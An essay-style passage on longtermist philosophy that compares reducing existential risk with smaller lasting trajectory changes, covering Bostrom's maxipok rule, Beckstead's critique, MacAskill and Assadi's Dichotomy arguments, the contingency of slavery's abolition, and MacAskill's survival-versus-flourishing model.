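Beckstead adds that faster development could reduce existential risk. He cites an estimate that the risk of an impact by a 10-kilometre asteroid, the size that many scientists think killed the dinosaurs, is about one in a million per century. Learning to track and deflect such asteroids one year sooner would avoid about a 1-in-100-million risk. If the impact would have ended humanity, and humanity's expected future is 10 billion years, this would save an expected 100 years of civilization.

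But faster progress could bring dangerous technologies sooner. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that the case for progress is weak until we know whether it also hastens humanity's end. He suggests either studying that question or speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others.

A diminution, the opposite of an enhancement, lowers the value of every year by a fixed percentage. The treaty that reduces all resources by a tenth is roughly a 10% diminution, and a dystopia that keeps 5% of the possible value is a 95% diminution. Ord holds that at most about a tenth of *V* could remain after an existential catastrophe, so only the dystopia qualifies. The same formula covers both cases, and the mathematics does not require the threshold to be a tenth.

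A comment in the online discussion *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* argues that a focus on drastic changes makes sense for how long humanity lasts but not for how good its future is. Humanity will plausibly either die out within a thousand years or survive for billions, with little chance of anything in between, but the average value of its future could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best. Much of the case for attending to smaller changes depends on this claim about value, which is an assumption.

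### Changes that would have happened anyway

Enhancements rival extinction risk reduction in the table, but real enhancements may be rare. Suppose reformers spread better values that make every year 1% better. If this would never have happened without them, they add 100,000 units in the example. If others would have done the same a century later, the reformers add only 1% of the value of the next hundred years, or about 1 unit.

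Ord considers this a serious challenge for many proposed enhancements, and it also applies to other changes. The agricultural revolution greatly sped up progress, but people in at least five parts of the world began farming independently, so the first farmers probably only made this happen sooner. The phonetic alphabet was invented only once, so it is a better candidate for a true speed-up.

Saving something irreplaceable meets the challenge more easily. If nobody protects the last dolphins of a species, nobody can save them a century later. Existential catastrophes are irreversible by definition, so preventing one usually meets the challenge too. For improvements in values, Ord thinks the best cases are those in which values are about to become locked in. Reformers who act before then can have a permanent effect that may no longer be possible a century later.

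MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* includes a test that combines this question with how much a change matters and how long it lasts. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give a formal version. They consider an event that affects some feature of the world, such as a law or a custom. Let *T* be how long the feature lasts if the event happens, Δ*T* how much of that time depends on the event, and Δ*V* the value that the event adds. Then:

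- significance = Δ*V* / Δ*T*
- persistence = *T*
- contingency = Δ*T* / *T*

Multiplying persistence, contingency and significance gives Δ*V*. For example, suppose a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods, and an event makes it exist in all four rather than only the second and third. Its persistence is 4, its contingency is 2/4, and its significance is the average value of the two added periods, (1 + 8)/2, or 4.5. The product is 9, which equals the total value of the added periods, 1 + 8.

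In this framework, Edison's light bulb scores very low on contingency. If electric light lasts a million years and someone else would have invented it ten years later, its contingency is 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001%. The QWERTY layout scores much higher on contingency but very low on significance.

### The abolition of slavery

MacAskill's main historical example is the British campaign against slavery. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the Atlantic slave trade at all considered it an unalterable fact of life. A small group in London began campaigning in the late 1780s, and within a few years people were sending Parliament large numbers of petitions and boycotting slave-grown sugar. Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. Its navy then suppressed other countries' slave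 trading for decades.

Abolition's significance is plainly very high. Its persistence is unknown because less than two centuries have passed since 1833. Historians have mainly argued about its contingency.

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. If he was right, slavery might have ended without the campaigners. Wyman-McCarthy reports that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits by showing that the slave economy stayed lucrative well into the nineteenth century. The claim about free-market ideas held up better.

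MacAskill argues that abolition was not inevitable, relying on research that, according to 80,000 Hours, came in large part from the historian Christopher Leslie Brown. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown explains that many people already thought slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. During the American Revolution, Americans blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American planters. These accusations made slavery a political issue and created the conditions for a movement against it.

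In his 2006 book *Moral Capital*, Brown called the origins of British abolitionism "deeply contingent". In the interview, he is more cautious about today's worldwide consensus against slavery. He denies that it was inevitable but does not claim that it was unlikely or highly contingent. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century and that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or force. But he thinks Massachusetts might have outlawed slaveholding even without the Revolution.

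Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify what abolition was contingent on. Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown emphasizes the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill emphasizes the choices of activists. The formal test measures contingency relative to a particular event, so its result can differ from one event to another. Brown thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if Thomas Clarkson, whom he considers the movement's most important figure in England, had died of smallpox at six. Abolition could therefore have depended heavily on the American Revolution and much less on Clarkson.

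MacAskill's choice of evidence might also make abolition look more contingent than it was. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, he says he concentrates on the parts of the story that seem unexpected and leaves aside resistance by enslaved people, because its causes are not mysterious. But because that resistance was predictable, it would probably have put pressure on slavery even without the British campaign.

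Some rough numbers show what the test requires. Suppose that the ban on slavery lasts a million years and that, without the British campaign, slavery would certainly have ended a century later. The contingency of abolition is then 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. Now suppose that there was also a 1% chance that slavery would never have ended. The expected extra time without slavery is

1% × 1,000,000 + 99% × 100 = 10,099 years

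and the contingency rises to about 1%. Another century of slavery would have been a horror for the people enslaved, but the small chance of permanent slavery accounts for almost all of the expected effect on a million-year future. Brown's judgment that slavery could have survived into the twentieth century does not tell us how large that chance was. He himself warns that counterfactuals are tricky and that historians' gifts are "retrospective, not prospective".

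### Broad and targeted strategies

Beckstead thinks it may be reasonable to ask which specific existential risks are largest and how best to reduce each one. He finds this approach less promising for smaller trajectory changes, because there are so many possibilities and their importance is often unpredictable. For example, nobody could have foreseen the lasting effects of Jesus's life. Similarly, even if abolition did permanently change the world's trajectory, nobody in 1750 could have listed it as a coming trajectory change.

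Beckstead distinguishes between targeted and broad ways to shape the far future. Preventing an asteroid impact is highly targeted. Improving education for talented young people is very broad, because its main long-term benefits would come through unpredictable ripple effects. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls in between. He suggests bringing about smaller positive trajectory changes through broad measures, such as improving education, science and political systems, and spreading humanitarian values.

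Suppose people will face a thousand decisions, and choosing the better option in each would permanently add one millionth of the future's value. Better education raises the chance that they choose it by one percentage point each time. The expected benefit is 1,000 × 1% × 1 millionth, or 10 millionths of the future's value. A targeted campaign that raised the chance by 40 points for a single decision would be worth only 0.4 millionths. Better education is therefore worth 25 times as much, and it doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the decisions are.

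But it is very hard to check whether broad measures like better schools lead to better decisions in later centuries. Their effects may not all be good, since better science could also bring dangerous technologies closer. Beckstead acknowledges that nobody knows how much the ripple effects of ordinary good deeds shape the far future, or how beneficial they are.

It can be hard to tell which actions have large ripple effects. Beckstead believes that preventing animal suffering in factory farms has very few. Brown, however, compares eating meat today to slavery before abolition, as a cruelty that people recognize but accept because it is customary. A campaign against factory farming would be a trajectory change, like the one MacAskill attributes to the abolitionists, if it permanently changed how people treat animals, but its benefits might be mostly proximate if it only improved conditions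 on today's farms.

### Decisions that people can foresee

Some decisions may be both foreseeable and important enough to list. In the example, if a single decision affected a thousandth of the future's value, raising the chance of the better choice by 40 percentage points would be worth 400 millionths of that value, or 40 times as much as the broad measure. A thousandth is also the 0.1% threshold that MacAskill and Assadi set for a grand challenge. Whether to list smaller trajectory changes therefore depends partly on whether the value at stake is spread over many minor choices or concentrated in a few large ones.

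MacAskill thinks influence over the long-term future may be unusually concentrated in our time. In Wyman-McCarthy's summary, he describes the years after the American Revolution as "a moment of plasticity", when values were in flux and history could have gone several ways. He thinks values today are similarly open but could become locked in. If so, a few decisions in the near future could matter much more than most past decisions, because their effects would not have time to fade before lock-in.

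This reply depends on our time being unusual, which MacAskill himself had earlier argued was very unlikely. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticizes MacAskill's two arguments and says that his definition of an influential time is ambiguous. But rebutting those arguments does not show that our time is unusually influential. Anyone who lists a particular decision still has to explain why its effects would last.

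It is also uncertain how many such decisions there are. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, contrasts the limited view that standard longtermist arguments support with a more expansive one. On the expansive view, there are many ways to improve the far future, and they determine the value of our options in nearly every choice. The paper reaches no firm conclusion about which view is more plausible. If the expansive view is right, a list of everything that could permanently change the future would include almost every choice people make. A useful list would then have to require a minimum size of effect as well as permanence.

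Beckstead's example of the US Constitution suggests how such a list could work. He says its framing clearly had the potential to change the world's trajectory, but it would have been hard to specify in advance what anyone should do about it. In 1787, people could have listed the convention that drafted it as a meeting whose decisions would be hard to undo, even though they could not have listed all the document's effects on later centuries. They could then have tried to give the delegates more time and better information without knowing which clauses would matter most.

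## Whether avoiding existential catastrophe is enough

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximize the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Someone who follows it can ignore smaller trajectory changes, even foreseeable ones, unless they affect that probability. Whether this is a mistake depends largely on how much futures without a catastrophe differ in value.

### The astronomical waste argument

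The case for maxipok grew out of Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", a paper about how much humanity loses by delaying technological development. Beckstead reconstructs the argument in six steps:

1. Humanity's future influence is astronomically large in expectation.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically large.
3. If so, what matters most is to maximize humanity's long-term potential.
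4. We can expect some of our actions to reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount.
5. If maximizing potential matters most and some actions reduce existential risk by that much, then what it is best to do depends primarily on how our actions reduce existential risk.
6. Therefore, what it is best to do depends primarily on how our actions reduce existential risk.

The early premises depend on humanity having a real chance of lasting. The philosophy paper *High risk, low reward* challenges people who accept these premises and also believe that existential risk is high. It concludes that such pessimism greatly reduces the value of lowering the risk. For example, suppose humanity faces a 20% risk in every century, forever. It can then expect to survive 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4 centuries. Removing the whole risk for this century alone raises the total to 5. If the risk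 were 1% per century, removing it for this century would also add one century, raising the total from 99 to 100. The gain becomes astronomical only if later centuries are much safer than this one.

Beckstead objects to premise 5 rather than to those premises. He agrees that preventing extinction would be better than changing social norms in a way that makes the future a millionth better. But one problem being bigger than another is only a weak reason to work on it first. We also need to know how hard each problem is and how many people are already working on it.

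Beckstead finds the same gap in his own dissertation. He argues there that reducing existential risk is better than providing proximate benefits or speeding up development, but he had not yet compared it with smaller trajectory changes, so he says it does not follow that reducing existential risk is the best way to shape the far future. Lasting changes in values and norms could make the future a hundredth, a thousandth or a millionth better, and he sees no clear reason to pay more attention to existential risks than to these changes. A small reduction in existential risk can add as much expected value as a small improvement in trajectory, so the choice depends on which is easier to achieve.

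Beckstead therefore rewrites the end of the argument. The new premise 4 is that we can expect some of our actions to change the world's trajectory by more than a ridiculously small amount. In premise 5 and the conclusion, he replaces "reduce existential risk" with "change our development trajectory". Since preventing an existential catastrophe is one way to change the trajectory, anyone who accepts the old premise 4 has to accept the new one. He considers his version strictly more plausible, though less focused. It implies only that we cannot rule out in advance that smaller changes are sometimes the best thing to work on.

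### Bostrom's reply to Beckstead

Beckstead published Bostrom's e-mailed reply. Bostrom first warned that weakening a principle makes it more likely to be correct, until it amounts to "do what is best". A philosopher who stopped there, he wrote, would have achieved "perfect sterility". He argued that to get something useful, we have to look at the world as well as at our concepts.

His main reply was that many trajectory changes are already existential catastrophes, because becoming permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state counts as one. He accepted that the concept is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If their value varies continuously, we need a more complicated calculation. But he thought extinction was "quite dichotomous", and he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would gradually approach the best possible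 course.

He also conceded that in some scenarios, people's values and how well they coordinate could vary more or less continuously, and the value of the long-term outcome would vary with them. He added that maxipok, contrary to a common misreading, is neutral between direct and indirect methods. If someone thought better schools would reduce existential risk more than asteroid defences, they would follow the rule by improving schools. Beckstead's preference for broad measures is therefore compatible with maxipok.

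Extinction would lose nearly all the value, but we can't infer from this how much the futures with survivors differ from one another. The point about radically suboptimal states does not cover a permanent loss of 1% or 5% either. Bostrom's reply therefore depends mostly on convergence, which he mentioned but did not defend. Beckstead agreed that convergence was a key question. He thought the astronomical waste argument alone does not show that reducing existential risk is better than other trajectory changes unless we can be highly confident that surviving civilizations end up close to the best outcome.

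### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi returned to the question in *Beyond Existential Risk* with a formula that separates the two ways an action can improve the future. They compare an action *x* with a baseline action *b*, which is to waste the time or money under one's control. The formula uses four quantities:

- *P*<sub>x</sub> and *P*<sub>b</sub> are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe if we choose *x* or *b*.
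- *K*<sub>x</sub> and *K*<sub>b</sub> are the expected values of the future if we choose *x* or *b* and no existential catastrophe occurs.

If we count a future with a catastrophe as worth zero, choosing *x* over *b* changes expected value by

*P*<sub>x</sub>*K*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>*K*<sub>b</sub> = (*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)*K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub>(*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>)

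They call the first term on the right the action's existential impact, which is the part of the change that comes from making catastrophe more or less likely. The second term is the trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe occurs.

In a hypothetical case called Strong World Government, small terrorist groups could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone on Earth. Governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making civilization 5% less valuable at all future times.

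If *K*<sub>b</sub> is 1 and there are no other risks, forming the government has an existential impact of (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and a trajectory impact of 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The net loss is 0.04, or 4% of the value of a future without catastrophe. Someone following maxipok would still form the government, because it makes catastrophe less likely.

The result depends on the details of the case. The table adds three variations.

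| Case | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| The risk this century is 10% | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| The 1% risk would otherwise recur for ten centuries | +0.096 | −0.05 | +0.046 |
| The government has a 5% chance of destroying all future value and otherwise does no harm | −0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |

In the third row, humanity would have only a 90.4% (0.99<sup>10</sup>) chance of surviving ten centuries without the government. The government would be worth having if it kept the world safe for that long. The original case counts only one century of risk, which matters a good deal because the weapons would presumably still exist after this century.

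The last row has the same total as the first, but replaces the certain loss of 5% with a 5% chance of a permanent tyranny that makes the future worthless. That tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so someone following maxipok would refuse to form the government. A defender of maxipok can therefore accept everything in the example except the assumption that authoritarian control would certainly make the future slightly worse. If such control usually either fades away or makes the future worthless, maxipok gives the right answer.

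### Dichotomy

Maxipok is vague about how good an action's effect on existential risk has to be. MacAskill and Assadi criticize a version that applies to the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future. Under this version, any action that is near the best available overall is also nearly as good in existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact should achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

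Suppose one action would gain 10 units of value, all by making catastrophe less likely. Another would gain 11 units, 2 by making catastrophe less likely and 9 by improving futures in which no catastrophe occurs. The second action is better overall, but it gains only a fifth as much value as the first from making catastrophe less likely. If a high-stakes decision looked like this, their version of maxipok would be false.

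They argue that the best defence of maxipok is a claim they call Dichotomy. It holds that possible futures fall into two clusters, one near zero value and one near some very high value, with little probability in between, and that nothing we do can move a future outside these clusters. To derive maxipok from Dichotomy, they add two assumptions that they consider fairly innocuous and do not challenge. The first is that we can meaningfully change the chance of landing in the near-zero cluster. The second is that differences in value within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters.

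The last assumption needs to be stronger than it sounds. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and every future without one is worth 97. Raising that chance to 81% would gain 0.97, while making those futures worth 99 would gain 80% × 2, or 1.6. Improving the futures is the better choice, even though they are all excellent and the difference among them is tiny compared with the gap of 97 between survival and catastrophe. Maxipok follows only if the differences within the upper cluster are also small compared with the changes we can make in the odds of survival. A world government that reduced the future's value by 5% might leave humanity in the upper cluster and still do more harm than good. MacAskill and Assadi therefore concede more to maxipok's defenders than they need to.

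### Whether good civilizations converge

MacAskill and Assadi take Bostrom's remark about convergence to mean that a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would probably go on to achieve, say, 90%. They compare this to an object approaching a planet, which either gets captured by the planet's gravity or escapes, but never stays suspended halfway.

They consider the dictator case discussed earlier a serious problem for convergence, because nothing forces an immortal ruler without rivals to learn what is good or to care about it. Cultural evolution could in principle push every society towards a single form, good or bad, but a dictator could resist that pressure. A free society could also resist it, once its members understood it well enough to coordinate against it.

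A better argument for convergence concerns how people would spend extreme wealth. MacAskill and Assadi use the formula *U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is what someone spends on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral goods. Each additional unit of *x* is worth less than the last and soon adds little to the person's life, while each additional unit of *y* is worth roughly the same, because someone who wants to do good can always do more.

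For example, let *f*(*x*) be 100 ln *x* and *g*(*y*) be 0.01*y*. The next unit of selfish spending is worth 100/*x*, which falls to 0.01 when *x* reaches 10,000. A person with 20,000 units would spend half of them selfishly, and a person with a billion would spend 99.999% on moral goods. If almost everyone has at least a weak moral motive, a sufficiently rich civilization would devote nearly all its resources to doing good.

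MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wishes also keep growing with wealth. A person might want to live for as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as a hobby. The desire to be the richest person alive is limited for each individual, since nobody can do better than first place, but if many people share it, their total demand for resources is unlimited. People might also have strong moral preferences for the wrong things, such as filling the galaxy with temples to their god.

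A reader responding to *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that moral preferences might converge anyway. If people want to do whatever is right, without being committed to a particular cause, and are unsure what that is, then sharing information should make their moral beliefs more alike, and so too the futures they create. It would not have this effect on two people who care about different things, such as one who wants to help chickens and another who wants to help cows.

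But the agreement theorems behind this suggestion assume that people share prior beliefs, and people with different moral starting points may not. Sharing information also does not ensure that anyone reaches the truth, and the suggestion does not apply to rulers who do not want to do what is right. Convergence remains possible, but maxipok requires it to be both very likely and almost complete, and nobody in this exchange has given strong evidence that it would be.

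### An upper limit on value

Even if civilizations do not converge, nearly all surviving futures might have similar value because there is a limit to how good things can get. MacAskill and Assadi give a version of utilitarianism with such a limit:

*V* = *f*(*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *v*<sub>n</sub>)

where each *v* is one individual's wellbeing and *f* always rises but never exceeds a fixed maximum. One suitable function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. If total wellbeing is 1, the outcome is worth 0.76. If it is 3, the outcome is worth 0.995, and no future, however large, is worth more than 1. A pleasant civilization with a total of 3 would therefore already be near the best.

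This defence succeeds only if the limit falls within a narrow range. The limit must be low enough that most surviving futures come close to it, but high enough that the world has not already reached it. If the world had already reached it, there would be little left to gain from survival.

A limited scale also makes the value of our future depend on distant events. If civilizations elsewhere had already produced 3, adding 3 more on Earth would raise the value of the universe by only about 0.005. Beckstead describes a case in which world leaders decide to build an asteroid defence for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth came from people in an inaccessible region of spacetime, where vast numbers once had wonderful lives. The leaders conclude that protecting humanity is now much less important. Beckstead considers this conclusion unreasonable, and MacAskill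 and Assadi think it absurd for ancient societies or alien civilizations to affect what we should do today.

If the rest of the universe contains a great deal of value, our effect on the total will be small. Over small changes, a curve such as tanh is nearly a straight line, so doubling our contribution will nearly double the value it adds. The upper limit on value would then have little effect on our decisions, and large differences between futures in which we survive would matter again.

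A limit on how good the future can be also doesn't imply a limit on how bad it can be. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an "infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. People today can let this happen or build a technology that will either end civilization painlessly before the infernotopia begins or make the infernotopia ten times as large. If ten times as many victims make it ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. They find it at least fairly plausible that badness grows in proportion to the number of victims, and they doubt that it has any limit.

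Suppose a pleasant civilization is close to the best possible outcome, but badness grows with the number of star systems devoted to it. Bad futures would then vary enormously in value, and making a terrible one less terrible could be the best thing anyone can do. The implication for human survival is even more troubling for a defender of maxipok. Because about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are accessible, the worst outcome would be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best would be good. Even a minuscule chance of that outcome would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so people who believed this would have a reason to promote extinction rather than prevent it.

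A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objected that lives not worth living would be rare as long as future beings could end their own lives, except where someone creates suffering to threaten altruists. But a being in a tyrant's computer might be unable to end its life. With stakes of 10<sup>22</sup> to one, such cases would have to be almost impossible for the objection to restore the case for survival. The upper limit is the weakest of the three defences of Dichotomy, because anyone who relies on it also needs a limit on badness, which is much harder to believe.

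### Whether the best uses of resources are vastly better

The third defence of Dichotomy is that the best way to use matter and energy may produce so much more value than anything else people are likely to do that every other future is worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call this "extremity of the best", and it requires neither convergence nor a limit on value. They use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure were the only good, for example, valorium might be the computer hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule.

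Extremity of the best is the claim that the most efficient uses of resources produce, on average, more than a thousand times as much value per unit as likely uses that have positive value but fall well short of the best. The most efficient uses are those at least 90% as efficient as the very best.

Even if almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, that would not by itself make a valuable future unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi note that almost all possible arrangements of matter are not working cars either, yet General Motors is not unlikely to produce one. The likelihood of a valuable future depends on how future people use resources, and they will be trying to make something they want.

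The evidence is mixed on whether the best human experiences are far better than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic seizures. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure follows the same pattern. Both findings could be true if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience but differs greatly between kinds. For example, holding a newborn may be vastly better than eating ice cream, even though holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

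MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between two ways of spending ten years. In the first, every moment is as good as the best experiences of their lives so far. In the second, they have three days of the best possible experience, followed by a neutral existence for the rest. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so preferring the first implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have had. Most people would probably prefer the first or be unsure.

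This evidence is weak on both sides. A ratio of two in a survey is far from a ratio of a thousand, and people who have never had the best possible experience may be unable to imagine it. Evolution may explain why extreme pain comes more easily to us than extreme joy, since an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes by being eaten, but nothing can improve them that much so quickly. Other beings might have joys as intense as our worst pains. MacAskill and Assadi recommend agnosticism, and they find the question even harder for theories on which knowledge, beauty or getting what one wants is valuable.

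### Divided resources

MacAskill and Assadi argue that Dichotomy could be false even if valorium is thousands of times better than everything else, because different groups might control different parts of the universe. If one group with 30% of the resources made valorium and the rest built temples, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum. The same could happen if each person spent 30% of their wealth on valorium. Giving better values slightly more influence when people divided up space might raise the share to 31%. That would be a huge benefit, but it would not prevent an existential catastrophe.

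A commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggested that division could support Dichotomy. With a vast number of groups, their differences would average out. Total value would be similar in almost every surviving future and hard to influence, so the main task would be to avoid extinction before the division. For example, if a million equal groups each had an independent 30% chance of making valorium, the share of resources used for it would almost certainly be between 29.8% and 30.2%.

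The arithmetic is correct, but people could still change the total it predicts. If they spread better values before the division and so raised each group's chance to 31%, the total would rise to about 31% however many groups there were. Outcomes would still cluster around extinction and survival, but people would have moved the survival cluster, which Dichotomy rules out. The number of groups matters less than whether people can influence what the groups have in common before they separate.

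Divided resources are therefore the most serious problem for Dichotomy. But the objection assumes that groups stay divided, and that those with better values do not buy out or persuade the others. MacAskill and Assadi give reasons to expect that star systems would be easy to defend, including the distances between them and the protective dust clouds that could surround them. These defences would prevent conquest, but groups could still trade with each other and try to change each other's values.

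### Uncertainty about Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi add that we should be unsure about all of these claims. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that every future is worth either 0 or 100, and a 50% chance that futures are spread evenly between those values. Averaging the two views spreads half the probability across the whole range. Being unsure whether Dichotomy is true therefore seems to lead to a distribution in which it is false.

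They admit that this is too quick. If much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, Dichotomy should get more weight than its probability alone would suggest. For example, someone might think that without convergence on the good there are no objective moral facts, and that without such facts little is at stake. They reply that objective moral facts would not guarantee convergence, since people who knew that a moral argument would change their minds could bind themselves in advance to their original goals.

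To judge how extremely good the best outcome is, we have to compare amounts of value across moral theories that measure it differently. We could assume, for instance, that all theories agree on how much better the best outcome is than an empty universe, in which case the best future matters equally on every theory. Or we could assume that they agree on how bad it is to stub a toe, in which case theories with extremely good best outcomes matter more.

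The toe method can let the least likely theories dominate. Suppose we give a 50% chance to the best use being 10 times as good as typical uses, a 5% chance to 1,000 times and a 0.5% chance to 100,000 times. Multiplying each ratio by its probability gives 5, 50 and 500, so the least likely theory contributes the most. A still more extreme theory would contribute even more, and the total grows without limit as we add such theories. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that the method gives too much weight to extreme theories.

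Even so, their argument from uncertainty only gives people a reason not to assume Dichotomy, and so not to dismiss trajectory changes. They still need to show that someone knows how to bring about good ones, and to answer the separate claim that only catastrophes have lasting effects.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

One commenter on *Against Maxipok* objected that maxipok is a rule of thumb and so cannot be false, since nobody expects it to be right every time. The commenter thought the fair test was how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might realistically follow. On this view, MacAskill and Assadi had refuted a stronger claim that Bostrom might never have accepted.

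The same commenter proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. Many things could permanently move humanity away from the best outcomes, and perhaps most of them would leave the future worth less than 10% of what it could otherwise have been. Those would themselves be existential catastrophes, so someone following maxipok would already try to prevent them. The commenter accepted that there would be exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilization that used its half well and one that did not.

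This is the most promising defence of maxipok, because it allows for exceptions and still guides most decisions. But even rare exceptions might be the best problems to work on. Suppose that nine in ten permanent mistakes destroy nearly all value and the tenth destroys 5% of it. If people can do very little about the nine but could easily prevent the tenth, they should work on the tenth.

The commenter also noted that showing the rule to be wrong in some cases does not provide a better one. MacAskill and Assadi suggest several ways of influencing what becomes permanent, but do not argue that pursuing them would achieve more than following maxipok. This is the weakest part of their case. Their Strong World Government example shows that the rule can fail, but they chose the 5% figure for the loss. A real government facing such a choice would have to estimate the loss, and might well convince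 itself of a figure that was too low or too high.

Another commenter argued that maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might all agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. By contrast, a reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, the newsletter version of the summary, objected that people disagree about whether slowing AI development or continuing it would reduce existential risk, so even agreement on maxipok would leave them without a plan.

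The two sides agree on one aim. In his e-mail, Bostrom suggested that people could converge on creating a civilization that can be trusted to resolve moral questions well and to find acceptable compromises where it can't. The online essay *Beyond Maxipok* treats avoiding existential risk as necessary but not sufficient, and proposes that people also try to put the world in a position to begin a good process of reflection. It warns against committing to a particular version of that process yet, because nobody understands what a good one requires.

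### Surviving and flourishing

The dispute about Dichotomy concerns how the value of surviving futures varies. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) uses a simpler model that needs only their average value. It treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers. Surviving, *S*, is the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value. Flourishing, *F*, is the value of the future if we avoid such an outcome, as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve.

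He illustrates the model with a survival probability of 80% and a flourishing value of 10%, which he says are close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best future. Removing every threat to survival would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising flourishing to 100% instead would make the future worth 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would be as good as removing every threat to survival.

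The ratio between the two gains is *S*(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *S*)*F*), and it is very sensitive to the inputs. The first two rows of the table use MacAskill's figures. The other rows keep his 80% chance of survival but assume surviving futures are better.

| Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Gain from solving flourishing ÷ gain from solving survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
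| 80% | 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.44 |

Someone who expects surviving civilizations to converge on a future 90% as good as the best one would consider survival the larger problem. MacAskill's factor of 36 depends on the opposite view, that a flourishing future is a narrow target and future people are unlikely to aim at it. He and Fin Moorhouse defend this view in later essays in the series.

The model also compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. For small changes, as in Ord's framework, raising either number by the same percentage has the same effect on the value of the future. The flourishing problem is larger in scale, so there is more room for improvement, but a given amount of work won't necessarily achieve more. MacAskill acknowledges this. He thinks flourishing is larger and more neglected than survival but probably harder to influence, and he considers this difficulty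 the strongest argument against his view. He claims only that work on the two has roughly similar priority. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed version of the model.

Multiplying the chance of survival by the value of the future if we survive is simplest if the two are independent, but MacAskill gives a reason to think they are not. A world that only just escapes extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable, so the futures we save by preventing extinction may be worse than average. If they were worth only 5% of the best future rather than 10%, eliminating a 20% risk of extinction would gain 1 percentage point (0.2 × 0.05) instead of 2.

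Surviving, as opposed to flourishing, also differs from avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* defines failure to survive as anything in the near term that permanently leaves the future with almost no value, whether or not people go extinct. In MacAskill's model, the pleasant future with 5% of the possible value would count as survival with poor flourishing. If it is also an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom's definition seems to imply, much of the work MacAskill recommends already falls under maxipok.

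The same difficulty affects the formula for existential and trajectory impact. Suppose an action raises the value of the future from 8% to 12% of the best possible. The benefit is existential impact if everything below 10% counts as a catastrophe, but trajectory impact if the threshold is 5%. Writers draw that line in different places, so part of the dispute over maxipok is about definitions.

### The 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum

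The Effective Altruism Forum held an *Existential Choices Debate Week* from 17 to 23 March 2025, several months before MacAskill's essay series appeared. Participants debated whether, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of our extinction than to increase the value of futures where we survive. "On the margin" meant where the next available worker or donor would do the most good, so the answer did not depend only on the size of each problem.

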